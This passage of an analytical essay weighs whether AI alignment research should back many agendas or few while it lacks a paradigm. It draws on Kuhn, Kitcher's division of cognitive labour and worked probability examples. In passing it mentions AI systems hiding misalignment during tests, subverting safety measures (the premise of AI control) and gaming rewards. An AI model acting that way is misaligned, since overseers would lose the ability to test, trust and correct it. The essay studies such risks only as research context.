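# Many research agendas or few: how AI alignment should spread its effort while it lacks a paradigm

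## What does it mean that alignment has no paradigm, and what is said to follow?

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to behave and pursue objectives in ways that stay compatible with human values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds that they must stay compatible even in the worst case, under attack, and in situations unlike anything in their training. This condition accounts for much of the difficulty. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures, technical standards and law.

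Researchers disagree about how to solve the alignment problem and, to some extent, about what the problem is. Their work falls into research agendas, which are lines of work that share assumptions about the problem and its solution. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, listed about 70 agendas for the twelve months to November 2025. The reviewers grouped work loosely, by similar methods, similar aims, or who works together, and they split and merged entries as they went, so another team would probably reach a different number.

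Three examples show how widely the agendas differ. In interpretability, researchers work out what the components of a trained model compute, hoping to predict what the model will do in new situations. In scalable oversight, they look for ways for people or weaker models to supervise systems that outperform them, for instance by having two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge. In agent foundations, they try to define mathematically what an agent or a goal is, so that "aligned" has a precise meaning before anyone designs a system around it.

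Each of these rests on a premise that the others need not accept. Today's interpretability tools will help with future systems only if those systems resemble present ones closely enough internally. One theoretical agenda in the Arb Research list starts from the worry that later AI may run on a different computational substrate, such as brain-like hardware, and that today's tools would not transfer to it. Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, at least between strong debaters. Agent foundations develops theory before it attempts safe designs, so it depends on the theory being ready in time.

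### Kuhn's term

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used it for past achievements, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that drew a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to work on. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, for everything a scientific community commits itself to, including theories, values, instruments and techniques. The two senses are connected because researchers who accept a piece of work as a model solution tend to adopt its methods and standards of success.

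A field is preparadigmatic when its researchers work in competing schools and do not yet share a paradigm. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton. One school held that light was particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye gave off. With no common body of belief to start from, each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations. Kuhn considered these writers scientists but thought their combined output was something less than science.

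People who apply the term to alignment mean roughly this, though they differ on how much common ground the field has. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry about the problems that the agent foundations group Dovetail works on, describes a field that generally agrees on a cluster of problems but not on concepts, theories or methods. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses a stronger definition from the APA, under which a preparadigmatic science also lacks consensus about the true nature of its subject matter. The difference matters in practice because people who agree on the problem can at least ask whether each agenda, if it succeeded, would solve that problem.

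Alignment also fits imperfectly among the sciences Kuhn described. When he explained how a discipline organises itself around its first paradigm, he set medicine, technology and law apart because they exist to meet an outside social need. In this respect, alignment is more like medicine than seventeenth-century optics. Saying that alignment has no paradigm can therefore describe the state of the field well enough, but what the field should do about it needs a separate argument.

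### The inference

The argument that people build on the label goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment researchers have no agreed paradigm. (A factual claim.)
2. So nobody can reliably rank the research agendas by their chance of success. (Also a factual claim, about what anyone is in a position to know.)
3. So the field should spread its effort over many agendas, including ones whose assumptions contradict each other. (A claim about policy.)
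4. So the field should avoid early consensus. (A claim about policy.)

This report calls the policy in step 3 agenda pluralism. The rival policy, concentration, is to put most of the people, money and computing power into the few agendas that look most promising.

The same argument has been made about neuroscience. A writer in The Transmitter argues that because neuroscientists are far from consensus, a huge grant to a single project would be risky. The winning project would most likely be a scaled-up version of an established idea, the writer says, and it would draw in junior researchers who might otherwise have developed ideas of their own.

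Step 1 looks fairly safe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected and judged the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews from 2024 are weak evidence about the field today, though nothing in the more recent Arb review suggests that researchers have since settled on one approach.

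Step 2 is harder to assess, though Navaie gives good reasons for it. Nobody can ethically test an AI system to destruction if its failure could be catastrophic for civilisation, so researchers have to work from sparse and indirect evidence. A capable system might also hide its misalignment during a test, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a bridge or an aircraft. There also seems to be little independent checking. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%. Even at 28%, anyone ranking the agendas would mostly be relying on researchers' own accounts of their results.

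There is some evidence, however. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which sets out its author's intuitions, says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that this improvement is not keeping pace with the rising stakes. This could count in favour of the agendas behind current training methods. Whether it does depends on how far results from present systems apply to much stronger ones, and researchers in different agendas disagree about this.

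Step 2 also doesn't follow from step 1 alone. If researchers disagree, no ranking is generally accepted, but one of them may still have the right ranking and be unable to prove it. A ranking can also be partly reliable. A funder who can't pick the best of 70 agendas may still have good reasons to drop 30 and spread money over only the other 40.

Getting from step 2 to step 3 also requires a premise about how much funding an agenda needs to be useful. Suppose nobody can rank ten agendas. Splitting the budget evenly makes sense if each agenda can do something useful with a tenth of it. But if each needs half the budget before it produces anything, an even split produces nothing, and funding two agendas picked at random would be better.

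On step 4, *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* quotes Hasok Chang, a historian of chemistry. Chang argues that even a science that wants one comprehensively superior system may have to pass through a period with several, and that enforcing consensus too soon gets in the way. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, accept that a community needs variety, but add that whatever produces it can also do harm by stopping scientists from quickly agreeing on a theory that has proved successful. Step 4 therefore depends mostly on what "early" means, and the step doesn't specify when the early period ends.

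### Number, difference and agreement

Discussions of pluralism often conflate how many agendas receive funding, how different their assumptions are, and how much researchers agree. Any one of these can easily change without the others.

A field can have many agendas that differ little in what they assume. If ten agendas all assume that a model's written reasoning faithfully records how it reaches its answers, and that assumption is false, all ten are in trouble at once. Two entries in the Arb Research review differ much more. Iterative alignment, the reviewers' name for the routine work of nudging models by optimising their outputs, assumes, among other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without prior practice. Researchers in AI control assume that the model is misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.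 A funder who backs only those two has prepared for a wider range of situations than one who backs the ten.

The case for funding incompatible agendas also depends on how they differ. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* separates variety in one researcher's methods, in approaches to a fixed version of a problem, in ways of making the problem concrete, and in the choice of problem itself. The essay favours the middle two under the right conditions but is wary of variety in the choice of problem, on the grounds that researchers with several problems to choose from drift towards the easier ones. That would be especially bad in alignment, where the field has to solve a particular problem. "Incompatible agendas" in step 3 could refer to any of these differences, and the case for funding them is weaker when they disagree about which problem to solve. The essay also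 deliberately sets aside whether a field has the resources for the variety it recommends, so it supports step 3 more as an ideal than as a spending plan.

Agreement among researchers is also separate from how widely they spread their effort. Doctors who all agree that nobody knows which of five drugs works can fund a trial of each. Researchers who disagree about the problem may still end up doing similar work because that is where the jobs are. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment alone occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in company teams that adjust models after their initial training. People can therefore be spread very unevenly across a list of 70 agendas.

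Researchers can also agree on standards while disagreeing about agendas. Navaie proposes eight principles for how alignment researchers should document and check safety claims, and adopting a shared code need not mean abandoning an agenda. Shared standards would make it easier to compare agendas, which is the difficulty described in step 2. Someone who accepts step 4 could welcome such standards, provided they do not favour one agenda's kind of evidence.

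### Who does the spreading

Steps 3 and 4 are addressed to "the field", which has no budget and makes no decisions. The people and organizations that make the decisions are in quite different positions from one another.

A researcher has one career and usually needs years to become good at one agenda. A laboratory can run several teams, but it has to divide staff and computing power among them, and its managers have less control over what researchers work on than an outsider might think. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers will work on what they are going to work on. A funder can assemble a portfolio, a set of agendas each chosen for what it adds to the rest. A funder can also shift the whole field by accident, which is the worry about large grants in neuroscience.

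The field's overall distribution of effort is the sum of these separate choices, so advice that is sound at one level can be poor at another. Suppose that laboratories already fund nine agendas and neglect a tenth. A small funder that puts all its money into the tenth makes the field broader, even though its own portfolio is concentrated. If it instead copied the laboratories' spread across the nine, its portfolio would look diversified but would add no variety to the field.

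### Exploration and exploitation

The same point explains how a field can be broad while each of its members specialises. Choosing where to eat lunch after starting a job in an unfamiliar town illustrates the point. Trying an unknown restaurant is exploration, which means taking an uncertain option partly to learn how good it is. Returning to the best place found so far is exploitation. Exploring leads to some bad meals but better lunches later, so it makes more sense for someone staying for years than for someone staying a few days.

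Now suppose twenty colleagues arrive together. Each can keep returning to one restaurant until they know its menu well, and the group still tries restaurants across the town. This works if they tell each other honestly what they find and don't all choose the restaurant next to the office.

Research agendas take a long time to get to know. A researcher who gave one day a week to each of five would probably never test any of them properly, whereas five specialists could give all five a fair trial. Specialising is therefore a sensible default, but not a rule. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* contrasts Einstein and Boltzmann, who succeeded with a narrow set of methods, with scientists who reconstruct the distant past and have to use every kind of evidence they can find, because no single kind is enough.

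The restaurant example is an imperfect analogy because a diner knows by the end of the meal whether the food was good. An alignment researcher can work on an agenda for years without finding out whether it would hold for a system more capable than any that exists. Exploration helps only through what researchers learn from it, so if the trials are uninformative, funding more agendas gives the field more options but hardly any better idea of which to use. Breadth might still be worthwhile as insurance, since one of the agendas may turn out to work, but that agenda would help only if the people who build the dangerous system used it.

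## Why would lacking a paradigm be a reason to back many agendas?

The insurance argument for breadth goes back at least to *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017), which pointed out that safety researchers are preparing for AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. Each team has to make assumptions about that design, and some will be wrong. If the teams together cover enough of the reasonable possibilities, at least some of them are more likely to have prepared for the right one.

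### Covering the assumptions

Krakovna's main example is how similar future systems will be to present ones. A researcher who expects them to be similar can run experiments now and hope some results will carry over. For instance, systems trained by reward already find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, and a more capable system of the same kind would probably find cleverer ways. A researcher who doubts this similarity has more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for a different design that would be safe. Krakovna placed safety researchers in industry nearer the first position and those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on agents, nearer the second.

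Researchers also differ on how abstractly to treat a problem, and whether to define a concept such as "harm" directly or have the system learn it from human feedback. And they differ on whether a future system will be one unified agent or a collection of separately trained parts. In a collection, some parts could check the others, but Krakovna found that Eric Drexler had done most of the work on this possibility.

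A funder can therefore value an agenda without knowing whether it will succeed. An agenda is worth having if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions. Krakovna defended MIRI on these grounds. She granted that its research was controversial but argued that no other group was working from the same combination of assumptions.

But it's very easy for an agenda to be unique. If each of Krakovna's four questions has three possible positions, there are 81 combinations, more than the roughly 70 agendas that Arb Research counted. Most of the combinations that no agenda uses are probably unused for good reasons. Krakovna restricts the policy to *reasonable* assumptions, so someone has to judge which ones are reasonable before anyone can use the policy to decide what to fund. That judgement is a rough ranking, and according to step 2 of the argument, nobody can rank agendas reliably.

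I don't think this is fatal, because a very coarse ranking might be enough. Krakovna mentions filtering grant proposals for quality and then choosing by lottery among those that pass. This makes sense for a funder who can tell bad proposals from acceptable ones but not acceptable ones from excellent ones. It would make much less sense for a funder who couldn't do the filtering either.

Krakovna's 2017 list of neglected assumptions does not include large language models, which are now the most capable general systems. Krakovna thought that more people should work on modular systems and on less popular kinds of agent algorithm, such as evolution strategies. Krakovna also said that the field should look out for unknown unknowns, and large language models are an example. This is a reason to leave some money for ideas that fit no existing list, but it also suggests that a funder who carefully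 covers every assumption on a list is less protected against surprises than it seems.

### Partial answers

Another argument for breadth is that none of the existing agendas looks like a full solution to alignment. Difficult discoveries have often come from several groups who each understood part of the problem, with someone later putting the parts together. So the field needs more groups who see the problem differently, and enlarging the existing ones won't provide them. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives Adam Shimi's incubator Refine, which tried to help researchers create their own paradigms, as an example of how to diversify the field.

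Kuhn's history of electricity fits this argument well. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic phenomena. They explained repulsion as mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but struggled to explain some attractions and repulsions. Each group closely studied something that another neglected. Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors then produced a theory that explained nearly all of these effects about equally well, and the next generation worked from it. Kuhn says that in optics, too, all the competing schools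 contributed at one time or another to the concepts and techniques that Newton drew on.

Applying this to alignment raises two problems. First, an agenda that is "not a full solution" may be either mistaken or unfinished, and if it's unfinished, the best response may be to put more people on it. Second, the parts have to fit together. A method for reading a model's internal computations could work alongside a method for supervising its outputs. It's harder to see how a safety proof that assumes a single unified agent would combine with a design that relies on separate modules to monitor each other, since one system can't be both.

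Someone also has to combine the partial views that different agendas produce, which is a research job in its own right. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* describes several agendas in which researchers would synthesise ideas from different disciplines. A funder who pays for twenty partial views but for nobody to connect them is relying on someone like Franklin to come along and do it.

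### Failing for different reasons

Although the electrical experimenters disagreed, Kuhn notes that all their theories drew partly on the mechanical philosophy of the day, which explained nature by particles in motion. If that philosophy had been a hopeless starting point for electricity, a dozen schools would not have helped much.

Some people in alignment made a similar complaint about their own field in 2022. New research groups had opened, but the critics thought these groups drew on the same few ideas and that the field needed approaches that were uncorrelated with each other. Suppose three agendas each have a 10% chance of solving the problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they all rest on one assumption and succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 10%, even with ten such agendas.

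Suppose a funder already backs those ten and can add one more. An eleventh agenda that rests on the same assumption adds nothing, even though it has a 10% chance of working. An unrelated agenda with only a 3% chance raises the total chance of success from 10% to nearly 13%. I think this is the best reason for funding something that looks unpromising. But if the unrelated agenda's chance is really 0.3%, the total rises only to about 10.3%, and the money may do more good elsewhere.

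A more radical version of the argument is that when experiments are dangerous, theorists should let schools of thought multiply even without much evidence, as physicists have done with interpretations of quantum mechanics. But physicists have been able to keep working with rival interpretations for about a century because they agree on how to calculate the result of an experiment. Alignment researchers have no agreed calculation of this kind, so the comparison is less encouraging than it sounds.

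If five researchers start from different places and separately decide to work on interpretability, that is some evidence that interpretability is a good idea, and moving three of them elsewhere for the sake of variety would be a mistake. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if all five took the same course and applied to the same funder.

### The comparison with investment

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series by Hendrycks and Woodside, proposes a research paradigm based on the methods of mainstream machine learning, which is meant to add to current approaches, not replace them. The usual argument for pursuing several directions comes from finance. If the whole field backs the most promising direction and it fails, the field has nothing left.

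The comparison with finance is misleading in one respect. Investors diversify because they dislike variance, and many will accept a lower average return to reduce it. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe cares about how likely the catastrophe is, and has no separate reason to reduce variance. So backing many agendas makes sense only if it increases the chance of success, which depends largely on how much extra money achieves within a single agenda.

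Suppose two agendas have independent chances of success. The table shows the probability that at least one succeeds, under two guesses about returns.

| | Chance from half the budget | Chance from the whole budget | All money in one agenda | Money split between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish | 10% | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| Returns increase | 3% | 10% | 10% | about 6% |

Both rows are plausible for alignment. Extra people presumably add less once an agenda has hundreds of them. But it's hard to do research alone, so the second and third person on an agenda may add more than the first. An alignment method might also reduce the risk only when it is nearly complete, which would favour the second row. A researcher who is unusually good at one kind of work may also be much less productive after switching to another to diversify the field's effort.

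Another argument treats safety as a product of several factors, such as whether a technique works, whether it is cheap enough to use, and whether developers adopt it. If one factor is at 0.1 and another is at 0.8, raising the first to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising the second to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. This is a good reason not to neglect any of the factors. But the field would need work on all of them at once, whereas step 3 was about agendas that contradict each other, so someone could accept this argument and still fund only one technical approach.

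The series also mentions a drawback of having no paradigm: preparadigmatic research does not scale well to large numbers of researchers. This seems right to me. Newcomers to alignment may spend months deciding what the problem is, when in a field with settled methods they could have picked up a well-defined problem in that time. If many more people are about to enter the field, this is a reason to develop at least one or two agendas to the point where others can join in.

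### What Kuhn supports

People who call alignment preparadigmatic are using Kuhn's word, but Kuhn didn't recommend being without a paradigm. He wrote that effective research hardly begins until a community believes it has firm answers to basic questions, such as what exists in its domain and which questions about it are legitimate. He considered acquiring a paradigm a sign of a field's maturity. Before Newton, writers on optics used their books as much to answer rival schools as to describe nature, and many alignment debates look similar.

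Kuhn went further in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper he presented in 1961, where he defended commitment and called it "dogma". Schindler explains in *Normal Science* that Kuhn mostly meant a deep commitment to a paradigm, along with the expectation that its puzzles have solutions. Kuhn later regretted the word, forbade anyone to reprint the paper, and insisted that the organisers of a 1965 colloquium in London remove "dogma" from the title of his session.

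The case for commitment doesn't depend on the word "paradigm". People will spend hours on a jigsaw only if they believe the pieces fit together, and scientists need similar confidence to spend years on a technical problem. No theory agrees perfectly with the facts, so a scientist who stopped to investigate every mismatch would get little else done. Kuhn also thought that committed work helps reveal a paradigm's limits, because people who know precisely what to expect are more likely to notice when it doesn't happen.

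Karl Popper thought that scientists trained in this spirit were victims of indoctrination, and that such work would endanger science if it ever became normal. Schindler replies on Kuhn's behalf that there are good reasons for the commitment. Electricians accepted the new theory because it explained more than its competitors did, and a community keeps a paradigm as long as it keeps solving problems and nothing better is available.

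If Schindler is right, Kuhn's defence of commitment gives little support to concentrating alignment research now, because no agenda has yet earned that commitment. Kuhn himself said that scientists seldom invent alternatives to their theory except at certain times, such as the period before a paradigm. But he was describing what scientists do, which doesn't settle how much variety they ought to have.

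The defence does strengthen the case for individual researchers specialising, since someone has to work on an agenda long enough to find exactly where it fails.

### Disagreement as a way to spread risk

Kuhn comes closest to supporting agenda pluralism in a later essay. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five things that scientists want from a theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
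- **Consistency:** it fits together internally and with other accepted theories.
- **Scope:** its consequences extend well beyond the observations it first explained.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new findings.

Scientists can share all five criteria and still disagree about which theory is better, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, and it was inconsistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall. It was simpler in that it needed less apparatus to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, but predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system.

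Copernicus's system became clearly more accurate only after Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If every astronomer had chosen by accuracy alone, nobody would have done the work that eventually made it accurate. Kuhn concluded that this variation between scientists can be useful because it spreads the community's risk. Some scientists take up a new theory while it still looks bad on most of the criteria, and others stay with the old one.

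I find this argument more persuasive than the comparison with investment, partly because it doesn't require anyone to manage a portfolio. But it depends on conditions that alignment only partly meets. Kuhn was describing people with similar training who shared values but weighed them differently. Alignment researchers may not even agree on what would count as evidence of accuracy, because the systems they most want to predict don't exist yet.

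It also suggests a different policy from step 3. If variety comes from people making their own judgements, the policy should protect the number of people who decide where effort goes. Five funders who disagree would tend to spread effort across agendas even if none of them aimed to. A single funder with a rule that it must support incompatible agendas would also produce a spread, but the same few people would make every choice, and the rule wouldn't help if they were all wrong about what counts as reasonable.

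### Chang's permanent pluralism

For Kuhn, competition between schools normally ends when one of them produces a paradigm. Hasok Chang, the historian of chemistry, thinks a science can benefit from keeping several systems indefinitely. He has argued, for example, that chemists gave up too early on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. Kuhn's essay shows that they lost an explanation of why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory couldn't provide. The oxygen theory, in turn, accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. If each theory does something the other can't, keeping both is useful even when one is more successful overall.

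Chang's view would count against complete consensus at any time. That is a stronger claim than the alignment argument requires, since step 4 is only that *early* consensus is bad.

Whether it carries over to alignment depends on what the agendas produce. If they produce tools, a laboratory can use several at once, and one method may catch a failure that another misses. But a laboratory also has to decide whether to release a particular model. Suppose researchers from one agenda say the model is safe and researchers from another say the tests prove nothing. Chemists could live with that sort of disagreement for decades, but the laboratory needs a rule for deciding, and valuing both views does not provide one.

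### Other conclusions from the same premise

Some people in alignment accept that the field is preparadigmatic but draw quite different advice from it. One suggestion comes from Kuhn's remark, which Schindler also relies on, that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. On this reading, researchers should find out which problems the other schools consider important and solve one with their own approach. The common advice is instead for researchers to put a lot of effort into explaining their concepts and assumptions, in the hope that a shared view will eventually emerge.

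The electrical case supports the first piece of advice. The experimenters mostly read each other's work already, but their theories only loosely resembled one another. They changed their minds when a theory accounted for effects that each school had struggled to explain.

The advice is compatible with funding many agendas, but it adds a test that some would fail. If an agenda has run for years and impressed only its own members, that counts against it. I'd be cautious about applying this test strictly. Everyone studying electricity could see whether a theory explained conduction, whereas the most important problem in alignment concerns systems that nobody can test yet. Outsiders can also appreciate results on current models much more easily than theoretical advances, so the test would tend to favour experimental agendas whether or not they turn out to matter. It seems more useful as a reason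 to ask hard questions about an agenda than as a rule for closing it.

A second alternative is to work towards consensus deliberately. *Disagreements about Alignment* begins by explaining why scientific disagreements usually end. Rival theories predict different results, someone does the experiment, and over time one theory becomes hard to defend. Alignment researchers disagree about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans across a range of domains, which they can't yet experiment on. They may also have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

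Experiments on weaker systems might settle the matter, but researchers disagree about how much such experiments show. Views range from the most optimistic, that methods which align today's systems will align later ones, to the most pessimistic, that success today is no evidence about later systems. Most researchers are somewhere in between. Given the same results, an optimist could therefore believe that the problem was solved while a pessimist believed that nobody had started on the hard part. More research within each agenda would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

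As a remedy, the essay proposes that researchers try to agree on statements of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have made a meaningful contribution to aligning an AGI", even if they still disagree about which agenda is most likely to succeed. To reach that agreement, they would state their assumptions more clearly and invite others to attack them. Such attacks can be technical. Stuart Armstrong's work on learning human values, for example, gave reasons to doubt that one ambitious version of the project was possible under assumptions that had looked reasonable. The essay also suggests holding conferences on the foundations of different agendas and calls for more agendas.

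So step 4 conflates agreement on what each agenda would achieve with agreement on which agendas to work on. Researchers can seek the first kind while continuing to work on many agendas. It could also sensibly narrow the field. If nearly everyone concludes that an agenda would contribute little even if it succeeded completely, there is little reason to fund it, however few people are working on it.

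The essay acknowledges several risks. Overly harsh criticism could kill off a promising approach, and researchers who defer too much to one prominent person will repeat that person's mistakes. Examining foundations also takes people away from the research itself. A method may be easier to judge once someone has built it, in which case much of the early debate would be wasted. I think the red-teaming proposal is worthwhile despite these drawbacks, because a single sound objection to a shared assumption could redirect several teams. I'm less sure about the conferences, which could easily become another place for the schools to restate their positions.

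### How far ignorance takes the argument

These arguments justify some spread. If a funder can't tell which of several credible agendas is best, if the agendas would fail for different reasons, and if the last pound spent on each achieves less than the first, then putting everything into one of them is a mistake. But a funder who gives 5% of its budget to unfashionable agendas and one who gives 60% could both claim to be following step 3. To choose between those figures, they would need to know something about returns and about how the agendas' failures are related, and they can't infer either from not knowing which agenda is best.

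Funders who back many agendas because the field lacks a paradigm also need some idea of what evidence would lead them to drop one, since they should narrow their support as the field learns more. Otherwise, the field can stay divided for a very long time. According to Kuhn, no view of the nature of light was generally accepted at any point from remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. Funders could even prolong the division by accident. If they reward people for founding new approaches, researchers have less reason to settle on an existing one and do the detailed work that would test it.

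The weakest part of the inference is the step from "we can't rank the agendas" to "this unpromising agenda deserves money". Someone who can't tell which of five serious proposals is best may still be able to tell whether a sixth is serious. The sixth may be neglected because nobody has thought of it, or because several people looked at it and found it didn't work. In the earlier arithmetic, an unrelated agenda was well worth adding at 3% and barely worth adding at 0.3%. Someone has to judge which figure is closer, and anyone who thinks all such judgements are worthless has no grounds for choosing the higher one.

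## What do models of research communities say about spreading effort?

If a funder knew each agenda's chance of success and how much each extra researcher would add to it, the funder could calculate how to divide researchers between agendas. Philosophers of science have worked through this calculation under the name "the division of cognitive labour", meaning how a research community distributes its members across competing approaches.

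The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can work from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this particular structure, so they haven't found it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community needed a few people to choose the method that looked worse.

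### Thirty researchers and two methods

Kitcher assigns each method a return function, which is the probability that the method delivers the answer when a given number of people work on it. In his simplest version, the first people to join raise this probability a lot and later ones add less and less.

An invented example shows how the calculation goes. At most one of two methods is right: A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. If a method is right, n researchers succeed with chance 1 − exp(−0.1n), so one researcher has about a 10% chance, ten have 63% and thirty have 95%. A wrong method never succeeds. There are thirty researchers, and if n of them work on A, the chance that somebody finds the answer is

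0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.1n)) + 0.3 × (1 − exp(−0.1(30 − n)))

The two terms simply add because the methods can't both be right.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 57% |
| 27 | 3 | 64% |
| 24 | 6 | 68% |
| 18 | 12 | 71% |
| 15 | 15 | 70% |
| 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 0 | 30 | 29% |

The thirtieth person on A adds only 0.3 percentage points, while the first person on B adds 2.9. So it's worth moving people from A to B until the next person would add about as much to either method, which happens with 18 people on A and 12 on B.

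Rearranging Kitcher's general formula for the best split shows that A should always lead B by ln(0.6/0.3)/0.1, or about seven researchers. A field of seven or fewer should therefore put everyone on A, while a field of 300 should divide almost evenly, although both methods would by then have more researchers than are useful. Two funders with the same beliefs about the methods could rightly give opposite advice if one was advising a tiny field and the other a large one.

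The lead also depends on how far apart the methods' probabilities are and how much difference each extra researcher makes. If B's probability were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the lead would be about thirty, so a field of thirty should give B nobody. B should also get nobody under the original probabilities if each researcher made a fifth as much difference, because A would still need more people when the thirtieth arrived.

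The table also bears on whether a funder who can't rank agendas should spread its money. A funder who wrongly thought A and B equally promising would split the researchers evenly and lose about one percentage point, while one who correctly ranked A first but put everyone on it would lose fourteen. In this example, getting the ranking slightly wrong matters much less than putting no one on B. But the funder still has to know that B is a serious candidate.

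### When a method needs a minimum staff

The example favours breadth partly because the first person to work on a method is the most productive. Kitcher thinks this may be unrealistic and tries a second return function, in which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of people, then fast, then slow again as the method becomes crowded.

With thirty researchers and the same two methods, the best split now depends on how many people a method needs to reach its full potential. If it needs twelve, an 18–12 split fully staffs both methods, and the chance of success is 90%. If it needs twenty, the best split is about 17 to 13, which leaves both methods understaffed and succeeds 78% of the time. If it needs all thirty, putting everyone on A succeeds 60% of the time, while the 18–12 split succeeds only 49% of the time. If a method could not succeed with fewer than twenty people, the 18–12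 split would always fail.

People may disagree about how many agendas alignment should pursue because they disagree about how much an agenda needs to start. A theoretical agenda may need little more than a salary, whereas one that depends on training large models needs engineers and computing power before it has anything to test. The same budget might support a dozen theoretical agendas but only one or two that train large models.

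Kitcher also looks at rival theories, where part of the benefit of spreading effort is finding out which theory is true. He supposes that one of two theories is true. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains a large amount, u₁, if the theory is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that one theory overcomes its known problems and the other, given a fair chance, does not. Otherwise it gains nothing. When the community has enough people to staff both theories fully, dividing is better if

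p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, dividing is better as long as the favourite is less than 62.5% likely to be true. Beyond that, the community does better to act on its best guess. For a field whose members are as unsure as alignment researchers say they are, this favours breadth, but only if p is reasonably high. When neither theory is likely to resolve its problems, dividing the community mostly produces a longer stand-off.

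### Why anyone would choose the unpopular method

Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so a good split has to come about in some other way. Kitcher suggests that vanity helps. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize for finding the answer, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each researcher's chance then falls as more people join the same method, which can give them a reason to choose a less crowded one.

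In the invented example, a researcher who leaves thirty people on A to work alone on B raises her chance of the prize from 1.9% to 2.9%. Others have reason to follow her until 24 people work on A and six on B. Nobody then gains by switching, and the group has a 68% chance of success. These prize-seekers do slightly worse than the ideal split, but much better than thirty researchers who don't care about the prize and all choose the best method.

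In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else finishes a week later. This rule discourages crowding. The fortieth person to take up a popular method will probably not finish first, so she may have a better chance of credit with a less popular method, even if that method is less likely to succeed.

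Strevens argues that the priority rule works particularly well when a second success adds little to the first, as with the structure of a molecule. That condition is doubtful in alignment, where a laboratory could use two successful methods side by side. A rule that rewards only the first would give too little reason to develop the second. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, and that Strevens's defence of it depends on findings being replicable. Navaie found little sign of outside replication in alignment, which is a serious problem for relying on competition for credit alone.

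Competition also works badly when methods need a critical mass. Suppose each method in the example needs twelve people to reach its full potential, and all thirty are on A. Someone who left to work alone on B would cut her chance of the prize from 2% to 0.6%, so nobody leaves, even though the community could reach a 90% chance of success by dividing. If a laboratory of six moved together, each member's chance would rise to 2.5%. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy can be useful, because a laboratory director can move a whole group at once. A funder who hires a full team for a neglected agenda has the same advantage over one who lets six researchers choose separately.

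A more damaging objection is that the researchers in these models know too much. They know how many people are working on each method and how likely each method is to succeed with any number of people. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested what happens without this knowledge by simulating 500 researchers who choose between two projects. The projects had equal potential, but one needed more people to reach it. Each researcher earned a reward for what she added to her project's chance of success, a scheme Strevens had also studied.

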